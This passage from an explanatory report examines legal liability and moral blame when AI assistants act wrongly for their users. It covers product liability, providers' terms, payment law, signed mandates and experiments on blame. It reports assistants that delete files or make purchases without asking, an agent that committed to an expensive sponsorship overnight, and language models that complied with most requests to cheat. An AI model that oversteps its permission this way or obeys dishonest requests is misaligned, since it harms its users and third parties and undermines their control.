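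It is less clear how American courts should treat lost files. If data counts as property, an assistant that erases it has damaged something other than itself, and the rule does not apply. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that a computer distributor had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped information from its machines. In 2003, a federal appeals court held in a case about America Online's software that data was not tangible property. Both decisions depended on the wording of insurance policies, so they are only a rough guide.

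### The new European rules

The European Union has answered several of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It covers software, including AI systems that run on a provider's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave some people who run OpenClaw themselves with no claim against its developers.

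Tassos's loss falls under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. But under the new directive, a substantial update can count as a new product, so later versions of Antigravity may fall under it.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after its release and how the provider presented it. Google's description of Antigravity as "built for user trust" would therefore help a user's claim. The user doesn't have to propose an alternative design, though evidence of a cheap safeguard would strengthen the claim.

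The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, the destruction or corruption of data, and financial losses that follow from these. It does not cover pure economic loss, or data that the owner uses for work, even if they also use it privately. A photographer could claim for lost family pictures but not for pictures taken for clients. If the owner can restore the data free of charge, there may be no financial loss to compensate. According to the AI Incident Database, Davidov recovered his family's photographs through an iCloud feature with help from Apple, so he might have had little to claim even under the new rules.

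The directive makes it easier to prove a defect, which matters because users often can't tell why an assistant acted as it did. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the interaction log, which is a time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

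If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The provider can rebut all of these presumptions.

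Deleting unopened videos after a request to free up space looks less like a malfunction than erasing a drive after a request to clear a cache, so the owner of the videos would depend more on the log to prove a defect. The claim would be much stronger if the assistant had logged its uncertainty and gone ahead anyway, as models often did in the shopping tests.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made claims based on a provider's fault easier to prove. It would have covered whatever losses national law compensates. In countries such as France, those can include pure economic loss. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Someone in the EU with an unwanted booking therefore has to rely on ordinary national law and contract.

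### An unwanted flight and a deleted folder

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight, and it buys a non-refundable ticket when the user would have paid more for one they could cancel. Another assistant, asked to free up space, deletes the user's holiday videos. Both assistants guessed wrong when they could have asked first.

| | Non-refundable flight | Deleted holiday videos |
|---|---|---|
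| What the user lost | The price of the ticket | The videos and any cost of restoring them |
| Safer design | Show the cancellation terms and ask before paying | List the files and ask before deleting them |
| Provider's likely answer | Many travellers prefer the cheapest fare | The user asked for space, and the files looked unused |
| US product liability | Usually no claim, because the loss is purely economic | A possible claim, if the court treats data as property |
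| EU directive | No claim | A possible claim, if the videos were private and the user cannot restore them free of charge |

A provider could not prevent the second loss by moving files to the Recycle Bin, because they would still take up space until someone emptied it. The assistant would have to ask first, or start with files the user could download again. The loss on the flight is even easier to prevent, since the assistant could display the terms just before it pays. But the traveller cannot use product liability to enforce this, even if the ticket cost far more than the videos were worth.

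## What do providers' terms and payment rules say about who pays?

Providers' terms make the user responsible for what an AI assistant does. Payment law usually does too, because it treats an unwanted purchase as authorised once the user has given the assistant a way to pay. Consumer law limits what providers can put in their terms, especially in the UK and the EU. A contract claim can also cover money lost on an unwanted flight, which product liability normally can't.

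### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal AI agents, called dots. Users are responsible for what dots do and for transactions made on their behalf. They must also set clear instructions and limits, review what dots do and provide "appropriate purchase guidance". These duties come close to making a user's failure to state a preference a breach of contract. But what counts as "appropriate" is open to argument, because many travellers would book a flight without mentioning cancellation.

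Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for "all Actions" the assistant takes. The terms also warn that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that users should not rely on them without checking.

Google's (2026) general terms for American users make people responsible for what they do with their accounts. Business customers accept more responsibility under the *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which make them "solely responsible" for supervising AI agents and for everything the agents do.

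Google's consumer agent, Gemini Spark, can carry out scheduled tasks in the background. In August 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* described the user's "active supervision" as the most important protection against risk. Google also warned on that page that a user who is offline may not be able to stop an unintended action. Google designed Spark to ask before making a purchase but does not guarantee that its safeguards will work. Yet one of the main reasons to have such an agent is that it can work unattended, as Sebastian Heyneman's agent did when it negotiated while he was asleep.

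The table compares the three companies' American consumer terms. The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Cap on what the provider owes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
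| Cap for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 | $240 |
| Must individual users cover the provider's costs if others sue it? | No, only businesses | Yes | No, only businesses |

The caps would easily cover Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 eggs, but less than a hundredth of the Davos sponsorship. They set a maximum and don't guarantee any payment. OpenAI excludes compensation for lost data, and Anthropic excludes all damages, with a cap that applies if that exclusion fails. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

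The last row matters when an assistant harms an outsider. If someone sued Anthropic over what a user's assistant had done, the company could ask the user to pay its legal costs and any damages.

Loyal Agents, a project that collects and classifies assistants' terms, found no express statement in Anthropic's terms that the company is not the user's agent. This makes it slightly easier to argue that Anthropic owes its users a legal agent's duties.

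### Which company handles the complaint?

If an OpenAI agent makes an unwanted purchase through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, each company may refer the user to the other. OpenAI tells users to raise errors with their bank or payment provider. In June 2026, Link's help page told users that they were responsible even if the agent chose "a different product, merchant, or option than you intended", and that they should contact the agent's provider.

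Link's wording is also stricter than OpenAI's. An OpenAI user could argue that a purchase they never asked for was not made "on their behalf", but Link's wording rules that argument out. Link considers refunds of up to $500 per transaction if it charged the user twice, took a payment after the user had disconnected the agent, or processed one without the user's biometric approval. These are all problems with the payment itself rather than with the choice of product.

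Google's agentic checkout completes purchases for users. If the wrong item arrives, Google refers them to the shop, which may have its own terms. When a customer has allowed an agent to act for them, the American retailer Target treats the agent's purchases as "authorized by you", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Target's new AI policy delivers a blow to shoppers*. SlashGear reports that Target still accepts returns of these purchases, so the customer can often get the money back if the item is returnable.

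Under the terms of AI providers, payment networks and card issuers, the user pays first for an unwanted agent purchase and then has to find someone willing to refund it. The terms are much less clear about how those companies would divide the loss among themselves. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, also considers liability among them unclear.

### Limits on these terms in the UK and the EU

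OpenAI has separate terms for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and Anthropic has separate terms for Swiss and EEA consumers. This is probably partly because an American-style "as is" clause would often be unenforceable there. In August 2026, Google did not offer Spark in any of these places.

Section 49 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires anyone who supplies a service to a consumer to use reasonable care and skill. Section 57 prevents the supplier from excluding that duty, or from capping its liability so low that the consumer cannot recover the price paid. A higher cap must still be fair. Under section 62, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. If a term has two possible meanings, section 69 gives the consumer the more favourable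 one.

A provider can take reasonable care and still sometimes guess wrong. The user would have to show that the provider did less than a competent provider would have done, for example by letting the assistant buy non-refundable tickets without showing the cancellation terms. The user would need much the same evidence to prove a design defect. But a user who proves breach of contract can recover the price of the ticket, because the rule against recovering pure economic loss does not apply to contract claims.

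Section 46 of the same Act may cover deleted files. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented that kind of damage, the supplier must repair the damage or pay compensation. An assistant that runs on a user's laptop fits this rule fairly well. One that runs on the provider's servers looks more like a service, so the user would probably rely on section 49 instead.

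The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 uses almost the same test of fairness. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must also have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can ask the provider to fix it, and may then be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. Those remedies concern the assistant's subscription fee. Each country's law of damages determines whether the user can also recover the cost of an unwanted purchase.

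A provider could argue that its responsibility clause is fair because only the user knows their own preferences. That argument is good when the preference is unusual but weak when nearly everyone shares it, because the provider can plan for a common preference more easily than each user can mention it.

### Unconscionable terms and arbitration in the US

American consumers have no equivalent general law on unfair terms and mostly rely on the doctrine of unconscionability. Under California law, which governs both Google's and OpenAI's terms, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonably one-sided clause if the customer also had no real choice or could not have expected it. The more clearly one condition is met, the less the customer has to show of the other.

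Users can't negotiate an assistant's terms, so they can usually show they had no choice, but it is harder to prove that the terms are one-sided. American courts often enforce caps on liability, and a provider charging $20 a month can reasonably object to insuring purchases worth thousands. That objection is less convincing when the provider invited users to delegate those purchases and could have prevented the loss with an inexpensive safeguard.

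California also bars companies from using a contract to escape liability for deliberate harm. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule to caps on damages in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025). Harm from an assistant's wrong guess is rarely deliberate, so the ruling will help few users.

Many disputes may never reach a judge. OpenAI requires private arbitration unless a user opts out within 30 days of opening an account, and it bans class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule that had treated many such bans as unconscionable. Few people would go to arbitration over a purchase as small as a dozen eggs. OpenAI also allows individual claims in small claims courts, which is more realistic, but those courts rarely set precedents.

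No reported decision appears to have applied any of these American or European rules to an assistant that made an unwanted purchase or deleted files while acting for its own user. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved false information that a company's chatbot gave a customer, not a clause making users responsible for their own assistant.

### Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), it told businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a business must answer for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover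 for breaking consumer law.

The CMA expects businesses that deal with customers through AI agents to disclose the agent, train and test it, monitor it and fix problems promptly, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The guidance clearly covers a shop's refund chatbot. It arguably also covers an assistant that shops for its user, because the assistant's provider is using an AI agent to provide a service to a consumer. On that view, the provider could not blame the assistant for a careless purchase, just as a personal-shopping firm could not blame an employee.

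Even so, the user would still have to show a breach of consumer law, such as a lack of reasonable care, because a wrong guess is not illegal in itself. A provider could also be liable for a misleading practice if it advertised an assistant that always asks before buying but supplied one that often didn't.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

Under payment law, liability depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, not on whether they wanted the purchase. In the US, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A customer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card usually loses no more than $50.

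Suppose a user gives an assistant a debit card and asks it to find a good tent, and the assistant buys one the user never wanted. The bank would argue that the user authorised the payment. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. An official comment says the consumer is fully liable even when that person, such as a relative or colleague, exceeds the authority given. If a court treats the assistant as a tool rather than a person, the consumer is still liable, having made the payment themselves.

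The user would answer that they asked for a recommendation, so the assistant had no actual authority to pay. They could add that the rule about giving someone a card applies to a "person", and software is not a person. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the consumer to have started it. The user would therefore have to argue that the provider was that person. The bank would reply that the user had given the provider the card.

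The bank has the better argument if the user gave the assistant the card. The user's case is stronger if the assistant found the card details saved in a browser, or kept buying after the user had told the bank to stop its purchases. Even then, the user must not have benefited from the purchase, a condition Fowler would have had difficulty meeting if he had kept the eggs.

The user's argument is harder to make for credit cards, which come under Regulation Z. A purchase is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so a shop's reasonable belief that the assistant was authorised to buy may defeat the claim.

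A company cannot change these rights by stating in its terms that a purchase is authorised. The federal law behind Regulation E invalidates any agreement in which a consumer waives them. Target's clause may be evidence of what the customer allowed, but it cannot turn an unauthorised bank transfer into an authorised one.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which follow an EU directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove this, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, though it can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss. Customers can lose this protection if they fail to keep passwords and other security details safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence.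 A bank might argue that giving an assistant a banking password counts as such a failure.

The bank could treat the user's permission as consent to whatever the assistant buys through the agreed procedure. The user could reply that the law requires consent to the payment, and that a general request to shop is not consent to pay a particular seller a particular sum.

The user's reading is more persuasive in the UK than in the US, unless the user approved the payment in a banking app. UK and EU rules generally require the bank to tie such an approval to a specific amount and payee, but not to a product. A user who approves an £80 payment to an outdoor shop has therefore authorised it, even if the assistant put the wrong tent in the basket. The UK Supreme Court also held in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) that a bank has no general duty to question a payment its customer has clearly authorised.

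Under UK and EU rules, a customer who authorised a card payment without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the sum was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The bank must consider their past spending and the circumstances. The rule could help someone whose assistant spent £600 on a tent under a standing permission to buy camping equipment, but not someone who received an unsuitable tent at an ordinary price.

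### Chargebacks and returns

A chargeback is a card network's procedure for taking a disputed payment back from the seller. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that did not match their description. None of these applies to a tent that the assistant ordered and the shop delivered correctly. The customer could claim not to have authorised the purchase, but if the chargeback succeeded, the shop would lose the money even though it had done nothing wrong.

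For many goods, returning the item is easier. Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. The right does not cover perishable food such as eggs, hotel bookings for specific dates, or passenger transport such as flights. US customers have no general right to cancel an online purchase and depend mainly on the shop's policy.

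### How signed mandates record what the user approved

Banks and shops need to know whether an assistant had permission to pay. Google says existing payment systems generally assume a human is clicking "buy", according to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts Payments Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records permission in signed digital documents called mandates. The signatures reveal any later change to a document. Android Authority reported in 2026 that Google planned to let Spark make purchases through AP2.

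*Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a user who wants a particular model of running shoes the moment they go on sale. In the protocol's original form, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks the user for the terms of the purchase, such as the highest price, the size and the colour. The user signs an intent mandate containing them.
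2. When the shoes go on sale, the shop creates and signs a cart mandate, which lists the items, the price and the terms of the deal.
3. If the user is present, they check the cart and approve it with their own signature. If not, the agent relies on the intent mandate they signed earlier.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that the user or the agent authorised the transaction. The bank then decides whether to approve it.

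These records can settle several kinds of dispute. If the user set a limit of $100 and the cart came to $140, the agent exceeded its authority. If the cart listed a size 9 and the shop sent a size 8, the shop made the mistake. In *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, PYMNTS expects this evidence to reduce false disputes and help banks decide which payments to approve.

Suppose the user would never buy shoes they couldn't return, but the shop doesn't accept returns of sale items. The agent keeps to the price, size and colour, so the purchase matches the mandate. Google's original code for the intent mandate included a setting that required refundable items, but it was off by default. When it is off, the record doesn't show whether the user was willing to take the risk or the agent never asked.

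A mandate also cannot prove that the agent turned the user's request into the right terms, or that the user read them before signing. That evidence would have to come from the interaction log, which could show what the user originally asked for and whether the agent mentioned returns. Without the log, a signed mandate could leave the user worse off than having no mandate, because the shop can produce a signature and the user has only their word about what they wanted.

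A missing mandate can also be useful evidence. Heyneman's agent would have had no signed permission to spend 24,000 francs, so a seller who required a mandate would have had to check with Heyneman. But the agent negotiated by email, where sellers have no such check unless they ask for it.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets an agent buy something only if the user agrees to that particular purchase. The user first sees what is in the order, how much it costs and which card will pay for it, and then confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after this approval. The approval also creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches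 ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

This would have stopped the egg purchase, since Fowler would have seen the price before paying. It would also make the payment very hard to dispute later as unauthorised. The card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, but regretting an approved purchase does not make the item defective. The screen may also leave out an important detail, such as a ban on returns.

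Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. If users start approving purchases before the agent has chosen an item, they will no longer be able to catch a wrong guess on the approval screen.

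## Who deserves the blame, and whom do people blame?

Terms of service and payment rules often make users pay even when they did nothing wrong. Blame depends instead on what each party knew and could control. By that standard, the provider usually deserves more blame than the user when an assistant crosses a limit that nearly everyone shares. The user deserves more blame for leaving out an unusual preference or being vague on purpose. Experiments on how people assign blame give mixed results, and none appears to have tested whether people assign it differently when the assistant asked first.

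### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a bad outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts or could have found them out. A driver who has a seizure without warning lacks control. A host who serves peanuts to an allergic guest can plead ignorance if nobody mentioned the allergy, but not if the guest sent a note that the host didn't bother to read.

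Users control the instructions and permissions they give an assistant and, to some extent, how closely they watch it. They also know their own tastes better than anyone else. But they often don't know what the assistant will come across or how readily it will act without asking. Sebastian Heyneman chose to let his agent run overnight, but he had little reason to expect it to buy a sponsorship.

Designers can't know what each user wants, but they control whether the assistant can spend money or delete files without approval. They can also test how often it guesses wrong, as Shimizu and colleagues did with shopping offers. Designers can therefore still meet both conditions.

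The assistant selects the action, and its reasoning sometimes records that it lacked a fact it needed. Philosophers disagree about whether software can have the kind of knowledge and control that blame requires. Either way, blaming the assistant does not compensate anyone for their losses.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody has enough control to deserve blame. He was writing about machines that learn, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office building. His argument runs roughly as follows:

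1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone does. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for malfunctions. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
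4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information than the operator or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Suppose an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

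*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But the first premise requires only enough control, which can be less than complete. Dog owners lack complete control over their dogs, and still deserve blame for letting an aggressive one loose in a playground.

The fourth premise fits AI assistants worst. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, where nobody is available to check the result. An assistant can usually reach its user, though not always immediately, and most purchases and deletions can wait for an answer. If a provider lets the assistant act without asking, it has chosen to forgo supervision that was possible.

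One common reply to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for something they could not control at the time if an earlier decision led to it, as drunk drivers do. On this view, a provider is to blame for releasing an assistant that can sign contracts unsupervised, and a user may be to blame for giving it a task too important to delegate.

Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he considered that separate from responsibility for a particular error. He also thought statistics didn't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a mistake by one of them.

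Blame doesn't normally require this much foresight. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can be blamed without knowing whom they will hit. Statistics matter because they show whether the risk was worth taking. A provider that took every reasonable precaution and explained the remaining risk may deserve no blame for a rare wrong guess, so this reply only narrows the gap.

Another reply is that several people can share responsibility even if none of them controlled the outcome alone. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys the debate and includes Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine because they are morally entangled with it. Blame isn't a fixed quantity, so sharing it doesn't give everyone grounds to call their own part small, as people usually worry it will. If two people each leave a gate open and the sheep escape through both,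 each is as careless as if the other had not been there, although their shares of the bill for the sheep must add up to 100%.

According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no solution to the gap has won general agreement. Proposals that keep humans in control face much the same objection as confirmation steps: they could sacrifice the benefits of automation.

### When is the user to blame for saying nothing?

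A user is careless to leave out a preference if they know it is unusual, can see that the task might conflict with it and could mention it in a few words. The traveller who dislikes one hotel chain meets these conditions. The more harm an error would do, especially to other people, the more care the user should take. Someone who lets an assistant act freely on a computer shared with a neighbour should mention the neighbour's files.

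A user who reasonably relies on the assistant to take care of something is not careless. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before ordering, so Geoffrey Fowler had reason to rely on it. Similarly, if an assistant has asked before every purchase for six months, its user has good reason to think it will ask before the next one. If an update then removes that step without notice, the provider is to blame for the resulting purchase. But a user who has already lost files to an assistant can't reasonably rely on it not to delete more.

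Some people discover a preference only when the assistant acts against it. They hardly deserve blame for not mentioning a preference they did not know they had. They may still have known something more general, such as that there were sums they would not spend on a conference. It is fair to expect users to set such a broad limit if the product asks for one, but less fair to expect them to think of it unprompted.

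Other users are vague because it suits them. A restaurant owner might ask an assistant to get more five-star reviews and prefer not to know how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine.

In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a simple program to do it. In the second study, with 801 people, those offered the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and the study's figures for the program cover only them.

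| How people reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the die | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | Choosing the accurate examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing full accuracy | About 15% |

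Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may have lowered the last figure. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at how much people over-reported. Their explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat.

People don't normally instruct an assistant with a dial, though. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own account about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate among people who had to write explicit rules. The participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to. The dial result is therefore more a warning about certain controls, such as a slider for how "aggressive" an assistant should be, than evidence about ordinary requests.

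The bigger difference was that the models complied more often than people did. When participants asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the people who received such requests refused, even though complying would have earned them money. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may behave differently.

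A user who is vague on purpose meets both conditions for blame, because they foresaw the dishonest method and were free to rule it out. The assistant did what the user hoped, so it has not overlooked a preference, and the loss usually falls on someone else. Intent is hard to prove because an honest user could have typed the same words. If the restaurant owner learned that the reviews were fake, kept them and gave the same instruction again, that would count against them.

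### The moral crumple zone

Users can also receive blame they don't deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

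Elish argues from famous accidents. In 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and a misleading reading led operators to conclude that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found wider problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

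Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the control room's designers and the managers who had known about the faulty pipe for weeks.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

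Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they show that it exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Some experimental support comes from driving. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that people hold drivers responsible for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided once the automation failed.

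*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the same pattern appears in current AI products, where keeping a "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for the harm. One example is Google's reliance on "active supervision" of an agent that works in the background. The comparison with plant operators is limited, though, because they cannot choose their control room, while most people who use a shopping assistant chose it for their own convenience and could have bought the item themselves.

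### How people divide the blame

Early experiments on shared control were about cars. In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared cars that drove themselves with cars driven by people, and found that participants blamed the automated cars more, however difficult the situation. The results don't conflict, because the human and the machine shared the driving in the first study and drove separate cars in the second.

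*Intelligence brings responsibility* reports an experiment with an AI driving assistant that was either active or switched off. After a crash, participants rated the driver as less responsible (d = 0.54) and the assistant as more responsible (d = 0.95) if the assistant had been active. Here d is the difference between average ratings, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

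People who do office work alongside an AI system may not get the same relief from blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described errors by a two-member bank lending team, such as rejecting applicants unfairly, without making clear which member was at fault. Across four studies of 296 to 602 people each, participants assigned a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system rather than a person (d = 0.24 to 0.71). They did so even when they imagined being the employee, seemingly because they saw the AI system as less free to decide for itself.

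*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing how the completeness of an instruction affects blame. In each version of its story, an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the user's blame and the AI system's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The effect size compares each person's two ratings.

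| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| Money, with no method given | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| Nothing of the kind: the AI system chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The user received 37 points less blame when the instruction left out the method. But the user intended to steal only in the version that named a method, so the drop may reflect the difference in motive rather than the missing detail. A study could isolate the effect of an incomplete instruction by having the user want the same thing in both versions but mention it in only one.

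Blame for the user also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants judged the user less harshly but the AI system about the same. In another experiment, they described the AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out the model's plans. Blame for the user who gave no method then fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user's actions were the same.

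*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a story much closer to an overlooked preference. A restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who sells electronics. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website but doesn't mention the neighbour's data. The system finds the server full, assumes old orders no longer matter and deletes them without asking. The neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, loses $100,000.

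Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four such stories as a mock juror, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it acted "without checking with anyone first". Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

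For a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then redistributed the AI system's share in different ways. One gave all 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

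Nguyen and colleagues say blame "leaks" when the victim or the user receives more of it once the AI system is excluded. If the company should have absorbed all of the AI system's share, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. But that figure includes people like the second participant, who blamed the user no more, relative to the company, than before. In 27% of judgments, the victim or the user received more blame than they would have if the system's share had been divided in proportion to the blame each party already had. This is better evidence of a crumple zone, though some people may simply have changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still included.

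Averages can hide sharp disagreement about the AI system. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants gave the company an average of 70 points out of 100, the AI system 49 and the patients in the story 43. But the most common score for the AI system was 0, with smaller peaks at 50 and 100. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) offers a likely reason, finding that the best predictor of how much people blame an AI system is whether they think a machine can be blamed at all.

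None of these experiments varies whether the assistant asked before acting, and no published study appears to have done so. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults stories about legal decisions in which a human had more or less opportunity to intervene. But they changed the human's authority and the AI system's role at the same time, so their design cannot isolate the effect of the opportunity to intervene. A direct test could use the deleted-data story, with half the participants reading that the system listed the old orders and asked the restaurant owner for approval, and half reading that it deleted them without listing them or asking.

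### Why blame does not settle who should pay

People can be wrong about who deserves blame. If they blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not have avoided, that is a reason to correct the judgment rather than build a rule on it. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the related point that, in criminal law, the state should not officially condemn someone who did nothing wrong.

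How much blame people assign to each party also depends on how researchers ask. Carro and Lagnado's participants could give the user and the AI system 80 points each, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to take a point from one party to give it to another. Neither method shows what share of a loss each party should fairly bear, and assigning a share to the AI system doesn't compensate anyone for it.

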